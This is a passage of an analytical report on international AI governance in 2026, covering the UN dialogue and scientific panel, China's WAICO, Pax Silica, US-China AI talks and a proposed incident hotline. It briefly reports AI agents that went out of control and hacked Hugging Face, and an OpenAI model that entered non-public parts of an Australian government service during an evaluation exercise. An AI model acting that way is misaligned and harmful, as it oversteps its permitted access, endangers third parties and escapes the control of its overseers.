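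After the opening ceremony, the panel had about an hour to present its first report, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The later discussions had four themes:

- the opportunities and wider effects of AI
- gaps between countries in access and capacity
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including how to make national rules compatible
- human rights, transparency and human oversight

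Frontier risk belonged mainly under the third theme, where it had to share time with the compatibility of rules.

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office that Kratsios directs. Tanner and colleagues report that she spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the United States as absent from the dialogue or on its edges. "On its edges" is more accurate, since the United States sent a speaker but not a minister.

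Roberto Viola, who heads the European Commission's digital department, spoke for the EU. He called for discussions to start from "a credible, independent scientific baseline" and warned of a race to the bottom in which developers pursue advances "at any cost". This was closer to the concerns raised at Bletchley Park than anything in the American statement, but the EU did not propose a limit on what developers may build.

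Governments also disagreed about human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights in its statement, and neither did Japan or Türkiye, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Japan belongs to the G7, so this was not simply a split between Western countries and the rest. *Dialogue as Governance* found little in the statements about which forum should stop AI from threatening peace or security, and describes access to AI as the subject most likely to produce commitments.

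The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw agreement emerging on four points: AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks; gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine who benefits; governments must protect human rights, and children in particular; and nobody can govern AI alone. None of these points is specifically about frontier risk, and a chairs' summary does not commit any government to act.

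The second dialogue's co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder task. They must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). This gives governments a joint task with a date, which the Paris statement and the New Delhi Declaration did not. Governments could include frontier risk among the priorities, but the first dialogue's co-chairs noted that they still disagree about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

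### What the consultation can and cannot show

The UN consulted governments and others for six months before the Geneva meeting and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta report that over half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Only governments gave first place to capacity-building, which means helping countries develop the skills, computing power and institutions they need for AI. Most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, as did the social, economic and cultural effects of AI. More than 500 submissions called for the process to continue after July.

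The ranking suggests that officials and the people who lobby them want different things from the UN. Safety is also harder to dismiss as a concern of rich countries, because many submissions came from Asia and Africa. But the published summary does not break down each group's answers by region, so African organisations, for example, may have answered differently from European ones.

The form let respondents choose up to four of seven themes, as shown in the copies completed by the technology trade association CCIA (2026) and by the OECD (2026). If the UN ranked themes by how often respondents chose them, the ranking shows little about how far apart the themes were. For example, if 80 of 100 governments chose capacity-building, it would rank above safety whether 78 or only 20 chose safety.

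The safety option on the form, "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", covers much more than frontier risk. Both a group worried about unreliable medical chatbots and one worried about AI-designed pathogens would choose it, so the result does not show that the groups supported the Bletchley Park agenda.

Respondents also selected themselves, which favours organisations that already work on AI policy, because respondents had to know about the consultation and have time to answer. People who thought the UN should stay out of the subject had less reason to reply, so the 500 calls to continue are weak evidence of wider support. The sample cannot show what the public thinks in any country, or what the governments that did not reply would have chosen.

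A government can want AI capacity and still support limits on frontier AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan supported calls to pace frontier development at the General Assembly in September 2026, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". President Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress on existing promises in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026). An agreement on frontier risk would probably attract more of these governments if it offered them access to AI in return.

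Some critics doubt that access should be such a high priority. Aneja and Gupta, of an Indian research group, object that the UN assumes more access is good in itself and pays too little attention to who profits. They want the dialogue to lead to mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines for frontier companies.

### The scientific panel's findings and independence

The 40 experts took three months to complete their first report, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on jobs, democracy and children, which makes it broader than the second International AI Safety Report.

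The panel found that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling agents lag behind. If that pace holds, agents will handle tasks about three to six times as long when the second dialogue meets, ten months after the first. The panel also warned of the same evidence dilemma as the International AI Safety Report.

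The panel documented links between severe mental health problems and chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. It also found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries. Those countries can discuss limits on frontier AI, but a limit would have little effect unless the United States, and probably China, accepted it.

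Bengio and Ressa declined to make policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. They wanted the report to serve as a common baseline for all governments, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Leaving out recommendations probably makes the findings easier for rival governments to accept, but it also leaves diplomats to decide how much risk is too much, the hardest question from Seoul.

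Guterres called the panel "fully independent" at the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). A week later, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors disputed this in a Tech Policy Press article, whose headline states that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence".

Panel members who serve in a personal capacity do not take instructions from their governments. This is an important protection, but it does not remove their financial or professional ties, which outsiders can judge only if members disclose them. The panel also has some reason to avoid offending governments, because it needs the General Assembly to renew its mandate after three years.

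The panel is also linked to the International AI Safety Report, because Bengio chairs both. At a July 2026 meeting on the year's summits, which Tanner and colleagues summarised without naming the speakers, experts saw growing agreement about AI risks, partly because the two reports raise many of the same issues. This similarity is weaker evidence of agreement than it would be if the two groups had different leaders.

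### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, together with a thirteen-point plan for governing AI. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement at an AI conference in Shanghai, where it is likely to have its headquarters. China says the organization is meant to widen access to AI and help countries build their own capacity. Any sovereign state may join, whatever its political system.

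Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the planned organisation with 14 other AI agreements and bodies. They scored each one 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on various principles and then calculated:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2.0, the UN panel and dialogue together 0.0, the Bletchley Park summit −1.0 and the EU's AI Act −2.0. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, concluded that no existing organisation both had a development agenda and opened membership to all without a test of shared values.

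The formula is a rough guide at best, because it treats safety as the opposite of development. A body that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1.0 and appear to lean towards China's position, while one that gave them no weight would score 0.0, the same as the UN. China's plan for AI governance includes "safety and controllability" among its six principles, so a high score does not mean that WAICO will ignore safety.

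WAICO's membership is much narrower than its entry rules allow. Participants in the July discussion noted that the 29 signatories include no Western countries and few African ones, although African countries are among those it most aims to help. Some participants thought the launch was more about appearances than clear commitments, and that China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models.

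WAICO's charter matters more than its stated purpose. Guey and colleagues looked for a public charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, and gave WAICO one point out of five. They wrote in June 2026, before the signing, when it was still unclear who would fund the organisation and who would make its decisions. The founding agreement may have settled some of this. If China provides most of the money and also controls the decisions, other members will have little influence despite the open membership.

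### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Partnership

The United States has built its main grouping around supply chains. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing supplies of computer chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan, joined at its second summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

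At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on an AI Opportunity Partnership, which supports a pro-growth approach to AI. More countries signed it than have joined either Pax Silica or WAICO. Tanner and colleagues mention no joint work on frontier risk in their account of the statement.

Pax Silica's first practical project is a system for recording where chips and critical minerals come from and moving them through customs faster. It will start with a trial in Panama's ports. The State Department expects to fund three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. Several participants in the July discussion questioned what Pax Silica offers its members, since it has no public roadmap and little money relative to its ambitions.

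Many of the countries that joined want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, after the US government held back Fable 5. This gives Washington some influence over them, but also gives them a reason to look for other suppliers. Countries without their own models face a choice between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese ones, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Some companies already combine the two.

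Records of where chips go could one day help verify an agreement on frontier AI, because inspectors would need to know who holds large numbers of them. Nothing in the published plans suggests that the United States intends to use the system this way. China, which is not a member, would also have to provide similar records.

### The G7 process and the European treaty

The G7 countries started the Hiroshima process in 2023. It includes a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI and a framework for reporting on how they follow it. Officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026, adding more sources of data. But when G7 leaders met in Évian the next month, they did not mention the process in any of their nine declarations, even though they had invited the heads of leading AI companies to lunch. Their AI commitments were mainly about protecting children. As with the testing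 network, officials are continuing the technical work while leaders talk about other subjects.

Unlike the Hiroshima process, the Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty. It does not bind a country that has signed but not ratified it, so counting signatures exaggerates its reach. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Even if many countries ratified it, it would not replace the work begun in Seoul, because it protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not set thresholds for dangerous models.

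### Whether these bodies can replace the summits

| Body | Who takes part | United States and China | Main work | Place of frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN dialogue | 163 countries in 2026 | Both | Discussion open to all states | Part of one theme in four |
| UN panel | 40 experts | Members do not represent states | Yearly scientific assessment | One subject among many |
| WAICO | 29 signatories | China only | Access and capacity-building | Safety is one of six principles in China's plan |
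| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | United States only | Supply chains | Not a stated aim |
| Hiroshima process | G7 countries | United States only | Reporting by companies | Included in companies' reports |

None of these bodies has taken over the work that ministers left unfinished in Seoul. The UN panel comes closest to replacing something the early summits did, because it gives governments a shared account of the science. But governments already had one in the International AI Safety Report, and they lack a forum for deciding how to respond to the findings.

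The UN dialogue could become that place, and it has wider participation than any summit. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that including every country makes the process legitimate but also makes it harder to agree on anything substantial. The summits had the same problem as they grew. The dialogue's advantage is that its next co-chairs have to seek an agreed list of priorities, so governments will at least have to argue about what belongs on it.

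WAICO and Pax Silica mostly work on issues other than frontier risk, so a country could want cheap AI for its clinics and reliable supplies of chips while also supporting limits on the most dangerous models. Several participants in the July discussion still worried that the two groupings would encourage governments to see AI as a contest between two camps. Early signs of this have appeared in testing, where shared methods matter most for frontier risk. China is outside the network of government institutes, and in July 2026 a Chinese government research academy launched its own international initiative to pool methods for evaluating models.

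Scientific ideas can evidently pass between the two groupings even when countries do not join both. Participants noted that the risk categories in the international safety reports, including misuse and malfunction, also appear in Chinese AI law. But they did not expect the General Assembly to achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open-weight model.

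## The talks between the United States and China in 2026

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement gave neither side a way to check that the other was complying, and officials held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

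Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, where they agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The subject did not stand out at the time. Neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned their competition over technology (CSIS, *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*).

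### The weeks before the Washington summit

Xi was due to visit Washington in late September. Before then, out-of-control AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models and tools. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed OpenAI's management rather than the agents and added that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model had also entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

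In September, people inside the AI companies gave warnings of their own. One Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at what they considered reckless risks, and a senior safety researcher there put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at 10 per cent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". Sam Altman of OpenAI also slowed his company's development and wrote, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes both Amodei and Altman.

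Earlier in the year, the two companies had supported a slowdown only if their main rivals joined. The September announcements went further, although outsiders cannot easily tell how much either company slowed down.

On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI during trade talks in New York. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline. Bessent wanted the two sides to work out protocols for the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups.

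On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. The Council can discuss military uses of AI, which are outside the scope of the UN's dialogue and scientific panel, but a briefing does not commit Council members to anything.

In a statement published in the week of the summit, OpenAI also called on governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing security concerns and threats. The United States and China then announced something very similar, but OpenAI's statement is unlikely to be the source, because Bessent and He had agreed on a hotline by 20 September and their presidents had agreed in May to hold talks. The warnings earlier in September may have made the subject more urgent, as the theory that crises produce agreements predicts, but they did not start the process.

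### Two accounts of the Washington agreement

The summit was the first time Trump and Xi had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said that its development must always remain "under human control".

Each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages from both.

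| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The two accounts match on the main points. Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", though the term usually means a system far beyond human ability. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government used "AI" in its own text. The difference could matter if American officials took an "SI incident" to mean one involving only the most advanced systems, while Chinese officials expected to be told about incidents involving other systems too.

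Bessent described a fuller agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list testing. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the plan as coming "without a commitment to slow AI development".

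Chinese officials have publicly asked for something broader and less specific. Two days after the agreement, a foreign ministry spokesperson stressed the central role of the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The American government rejects global rules but has named practical tasks for the two countries, while China has published less about what they should do first.

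The dialogue is also unusual in being part of the two countries' trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first dialogue on AI under those consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue's leaders therefore have direct access to both presidents, and it can join a regular series of meetings. Bessent's department also has a leading role in the voluntary American scheme for early access to frontier models, so it may know more about them than a finance ministry normally would. But a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks, or one side could use them as leverage in trade negotiations. The two presidents extended their trade truce by only two months at the Washington summit.

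### What an incident channel needs

Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison is useful but overstates what the channel can do. Governments own their missiles and would normally know if they had launched one, but companies run most frontier models, so a government may be among the last to learn that something has gone wrong.

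Suppose an American company's model broke into a health database in Shanghai during training, much as OpenAI's model did in Australia. Chinese engineers might notice the intrusion and trace it to American servers. Without an explanation, they could easily take it for an attack by the US government.

The US government could not warn China about an AI incident until it learned of the incident itself. The incident-reporting laws in California and New York can give developers several days to report, and the reports go to state authorities, not to the Treasury. A warning over a hotline between the two capitals could therefore come days late unless companies also had to tell the federal government quickly. China would need an equivalent rule for its own developers.

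Each side would then need named contacts who are available at any hour, understand the technology and can speak for their government. Neither government has announced who will staff the channel. Trade officials could pass on a message, but they would need engineers to explain whether a model was still running and how to recognise its activity.

The governments also need to agree on what counts as an incident. They could define it by the harm done, by what the model did, or by whether the effects crossed a border. A low threshold would produce so many alerts that officials might stop paying attention, while a high one could exclude the early signs of a serious problem. Neither of the incidents publicised in 2026 would clearly have qualified, since Hugging Face is an American company and Australia is not part of the arrangement.

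Agreeing on what to share is harder. To give a useful warning, a government has to explain how a model got past its safeguards, and a rival can learn about the model and its weaknesses from that explanation. The former officials Chow interviewed supported talks partly because the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can see this too and may disclose less because of it. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested that cooperation might start with limited, non-sensitive technical information. In the Shanghai example, that could mean sharing the addresses of the servers involved and confirming that the company had shut the model down, without describing how the model worked.

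Finally, both sides need to know what happens after an alert. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. The two governments could agree, for example, that the receiving side may ask questions and expect an answer within a few hours, and that a warning is not an admission of legal responsibility. Exercises with invented incidents would show whether the system worked. These steps require little trust, and each government would benefit from receiving warnings even if it expected to keep competing.

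### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters account of the interview.

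This sounds much wider than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Its scope is uncertain, because Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The word "involved" is also vague. An officer who approves every target is involved, but so is one who switches on a system and lets it choose targets all day. Inspectors could not easily tell these two cases apart, because they differ in software and orders rather than in the weapon.

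The Chinese foreign ministry reported that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. It also reported that Trump called for cooperation, but described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Until both governments publish the same wording, the military understanding should count as an American minister's description of a conversation. It still concerns a subject that the Bletchley Declaration left out and the UN dialogue may not discuss.

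On the same day, Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but accepted that AI's harmful elements needed careful management. He can hold this position and still make a deal with China, because a bilateral deal sets no rules for other countries. But his position leaves little room for other countries to join later on equal terms, or for the two powers to take any agreement to the United Nations, as China says it wants.

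On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the best that China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few. He argued that American laboratories needed to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

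Chinese commentators had complained before the summit that Washington was promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial from 12 November, called this contradictory. Bessent replied in effect that the subjects were separate, since keeping a human involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

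Bessent is probably right about that promise, since neither country would fall behind by keeping it. The objection is stronger for any promise that would slow development. In Gan's model, a pause becomes harder to monitor as the lagging country accumulates chips, so export limits might make an agreement last longer. But they also give Beijing reason to suspect that American proposals for restraint are meant to keep China behind, which makes it less likely to sign.

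### Whether the November dialogue took place

There is no clear public sign that the dialogue promised for November met as a separate session. Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months, and on 10 November he expected the presidents' meeting to advance the dialogue. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date for the dialogue. A week later, after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described the next round only as scheduled for November.

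The two governments have published no agenda, list of participants or joint findings from a November session, and they have not announced that the incident channel is working. Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, or the governments may count the presidents' own conversation as the exchange. The White House's wording, "by November", would make it easier to count that conversation.

### How much the talks are worth

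Sceptics see the agreements as little more than a courtesy. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) described Xi's visit to Washington as "marked more by pomp than substance". Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete globally, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The agreements would not require developers in either country to test, delay or withhold a model.

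More hopeful observers care less about the content of the agreements than about the habit of working together. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (Associated Press, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, ABC News, 2026). The two governments also agreed in Washington to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, so the AI channel is part of a wider effort. Regular meetings between officials give each government more to lose by breaking its word, an effect that Axelrod and Keohane described.

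The sceptics are right about the content of the talks so far. The only promise with a date was to hold the next exchange, and nobody outside the two governments can say with confidence that they kept it. But the participation of both countries is a gain, because the testing network, Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization each include only one of them. Although the dialogue is small, the two governments have authority over most frontier developers, and the stated subject of their talks includes risk.

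The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Naming the contacts for the channel and publishing a shared definition of an incident would be modest steps that would let outsiders check the September agreement. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin article, calls that agreement a good first step but points out that an alert only helps after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants the two governments to discuss next what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on much the same question by February 2025.

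## Why the summits lost momentum: the explanations compared

The table gives each of the four summits a score from 0 (weak) to 3 (strong) on each of the five measures of momentum. The scores are judgements, and several could reasonably be a point higher or lower.

| Measure | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States taking part | 3: the United States and China both signed | 2: China attended but did not sign | 2: China signed, the United States and Britain refused | 3: 90 countries, including both powers |
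| Place of frontier risk | 3: the main subject | 2: one of three themes | 1: one short paragraph | 0: absent from the text |
| Specific promises | 1: a further meeting | 3: company promises with a deadline | 1: projects on other subjects | 1: company data on AI use by the next summit |
| Follow-up bodies | 2: scientific report, two institutes | 2: network of institutes | 1: observatories on energy and jobs | 1: voluntary platforms |
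| Promises kept | 2: second summit and interim report | 1: frameworks from 12 of 20 companies, no threshold proposals | Not scored: no deadlines | Not scored: first deadline is June 2027 |

The first four rows total 9 for Bletchley Park, 9 for Seoul, 5 for Paris and 5 for New Delhi. Most of the loss therefore came between the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the Paris summit in February 2025.

Cooperation on frontier risk later revived outside the summits. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). A good explanation has to account for both the sudden drop and this revival.

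### Rivalry between the United States and China

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case that rivalry between the United States and China slowed the summits, in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House. They argue that the United States has no reason to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Each country also fears that the other will build AI powerful enough to give it a lasting strategic advantage. "Whoever wins with AI wins," President Trump told reporters in September 2026, according to ABC News.

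Cooperation between the United States and China has not been lowest when their relations were worst, although that is what we would expect if rivalry had caused the decline. The United States tightened its chip limits two weeks before Bletchley Park, and both countries still signed the strongest warning of the summit series. It tightened them again three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026. In Paris, the United States reportedly objected to the wording of the statement, and Britain also refused to sign.

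Rivalry better explains why no summit came close to agreeing on inspections or limits on development, but it hardly explains why governments said less about frontier risk in 2025 than in 2023.

The remedy would be to start with the two rivals, the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an executive council with these two as its first members. Each would independently check the other's compliance, and other states with influence over AI development could join the council later. A small council can decide quickly, but most countries would have little say in the rules.

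### The change of government in Washington

Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. His officials argued against a focus on risk there and again in New Delhi. If the new administration caused the decline, frontier risk should also have received less attention from early 2025 in other forums where the United States has influence.

The G7 fits this prediction. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, found that leaders meeting in Canada in June 2025 mostly did not address the governance of leading AI models, despite the G7's own Hiroshima AI Process.

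The Paris agenda is harder to blame on Trump. France had set up working groups on its wider themes in the months between the summits, and the Seoul agenda had already broadened while Joe Biden was president. Wilkinson and colleagues also point out that Biden's 2023 executive order imposed few binding limits on developers, so the two presidents differ less than they seem to. Trump's government has since held back two American models and agreed on an incident channel with China, which suggests that it objects more to global rules than to safeguards in general.

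Other governments could choose forms of cooperation that the United States accepts, such as joint testing and direct talks, or go ahead without the United States. Waiting for another president would be a poor plan because frontier models' capabilities change within months.

### Competition for investment

Governments also want data centres, start-ups and jobs, and many fear that strict rules will drive these elsewhere. If this caused the summits to lose momentum, we would expect governments with quite different politics to have retreated from regulation, and hosts to have used the summits to attract companies.

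Wilkinson and colleagues report that France and Germany lobbied in late 2023 to weaken the EU's planned rules for general-purpose models. The EU later put more emphasis on competitiveness, and the British government, which had promised AI regulation, concentrated on winning American investment. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) compare the summits to trade shows. They write that the lasting image of the New Delhi summit was India's prime minister holding hands with a line of mostly American technology executives.

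The French lobbying is especially useful evidence because it shows that France, which would later host the Paris summit, was already worried about regulation when the series began, over a year before Trump returned to office.

A government that wants AI investment will not always drop safety. Britain wanted investment in 2023 and used safety to promote itself, and the EU kept its legal duties on frontier developers. No public document shows that France dropped safety to attract investment.

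If countries fear losing business by acting first, they could adopt the same minimum rules at the same time. The September call for mandatory testing is a step toward this. This approach would work best if the participating countries formed a market too large for developers to abandon.

### Access before restraint

Most countries do not build frontier models, and many want access to AI before they discuss limits on it. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet. The United States has almost half of the world's data centres.

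If Global Majority countries' demand for access caused the shift, frontier risk should receive less attention as more of these countries join. The New Delhi summit fits this pattern. But Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Bletchley Declaration, and the G7, which has no Global Majority members, neglected frontier risk in 2025. France also chose its own themes for the Paris summit. The demand for access therefore explains why New Delhi moved further from frontier risk than Paris did, but not why the summits began to move away from it.

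One remedy is to offer access in exchange for safeguards. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency that would share the benefits of AI and monitor safety rules. The agency could grow out of the summits and the testing institutes. Only countries whose regulation met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips.

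The plan depends on frontier developers needing huge numbers of chips from very few suppliers. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced that need, or if developers could spread training across many sites. Countries that already resent their dependence on American chips might also see the offer as a threat to cut them off.

### Disagreement about the evidence

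Governments can hardly agree on limits if they disagree about what AI can do. Wilkinson and colleagues add that companies control most of the tests and have commercial reasons to withhold the results, and that trust in scientists and public institutions has fallen in many democracies.

On this view, cooperation should have grown as the evidence did, but until early 2026 it weakened. Governments gave their strongest warning at Bletchley Park, before the first scientific report, and the New Delhi Declaration did not mention the second report.

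A better version of this explanation is that governments may respond more to events they can see than to reports. The American government dismissed "speculative risks" in February 2026 but agreed to an emergency channel after the Hugging Face attack, although the two presidents had been planning talks since May.

Joint testing and shared incident reports are the natural remedies, and would be useful even if one of the other explanations proved correct.

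### The design of the summits

The summits have no governing framework, secretariat or coordinating body, as Hickok and colleagues point out, and nobody formally tracks whether governments and companies keep their promises. Participants learned only in New Delhi that Switzerland would host next. With this design, we would expect the summits' subject to change with the host and promises to lapse because nobody is responsible for them.

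This explanation matches the record closely. Britain emphasised safety, France adoption and India access. The threshold proposals due before Paris never appeared, and the French hosts had no duty to ask for them. The network of testing institutes, which has a coordinator and a programme of work, continued.

The G7 is a partial counterexample. It has a fixed order of hosts and long experience of preparing summits, and its leaders still neglected frontier AI in 2025. But each host has a lot of freedom to set the agenda, so its example does not show that a stronger design would have failed.

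Just before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed changes to five parts of the design:

- **Hosting:** Regions would take turns. Countries in a core group would bid to host, and the group would choose two years ahead.
- **Secretariat:** A small team would stay in place from one summit to the next, while each host added its own staff.
- **Participants:** The core group would work on advanced AI, with the leading companies present. A second track on the public benefits of AI would be open to many more countries.
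- **Agenda:** The previous, current and next hosts would plan together. A committee from the core group would keep a plan covering several years and set the agenda on advanced AI, and the host would set the agenda for the second track.
- **Frequency:** Leaders would meet every year, with a smaller technical meeting in between to check progress.

This design would have made it harder for France to sideline frontier risk. The permanent team could also have reported that the threshold proposals were missing. But hosts would still have had the final say on what their summits produced, so France could have written a statement with only one paragraph on safety. The United States would have been in the core group, where it could have resisted any stronger text.

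The 16 possible members of the suggested core group include no country in Africa or Latin America, although Kenya belongs to the testing network. Leaving out these regions could strengthen the complaint that rich countries make the rules.

Velasco and colleagues accept that sustained political will matters more than any particular design. Several of them had a stake in the early summits, including Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's work on Bletchley Park. Since they wrote, two future hosts have been lined up, but the series still has no permanent team.

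### Whether a crisis is needed

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that better summits cannot solve the problem, because the main players want different things. The two powers want an advantage, other countries want access, companies want speed and secrecy, and international bodies cannot enforce anything. In their view, rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction unacceptable. They do not want a crisis, and they call their approach second-best.

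The argument is based on three earlier crises. One was the financial crisis of 2007–08, which wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset value and hit all the major economies at once. Officials understood how bank failures spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the powers to act. Governments made the G20 their main economic forum, set up the Financial Stability Board to monitor the financial system, and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. Poorer countries had little influence over these reforms, although the crisis affected them too.

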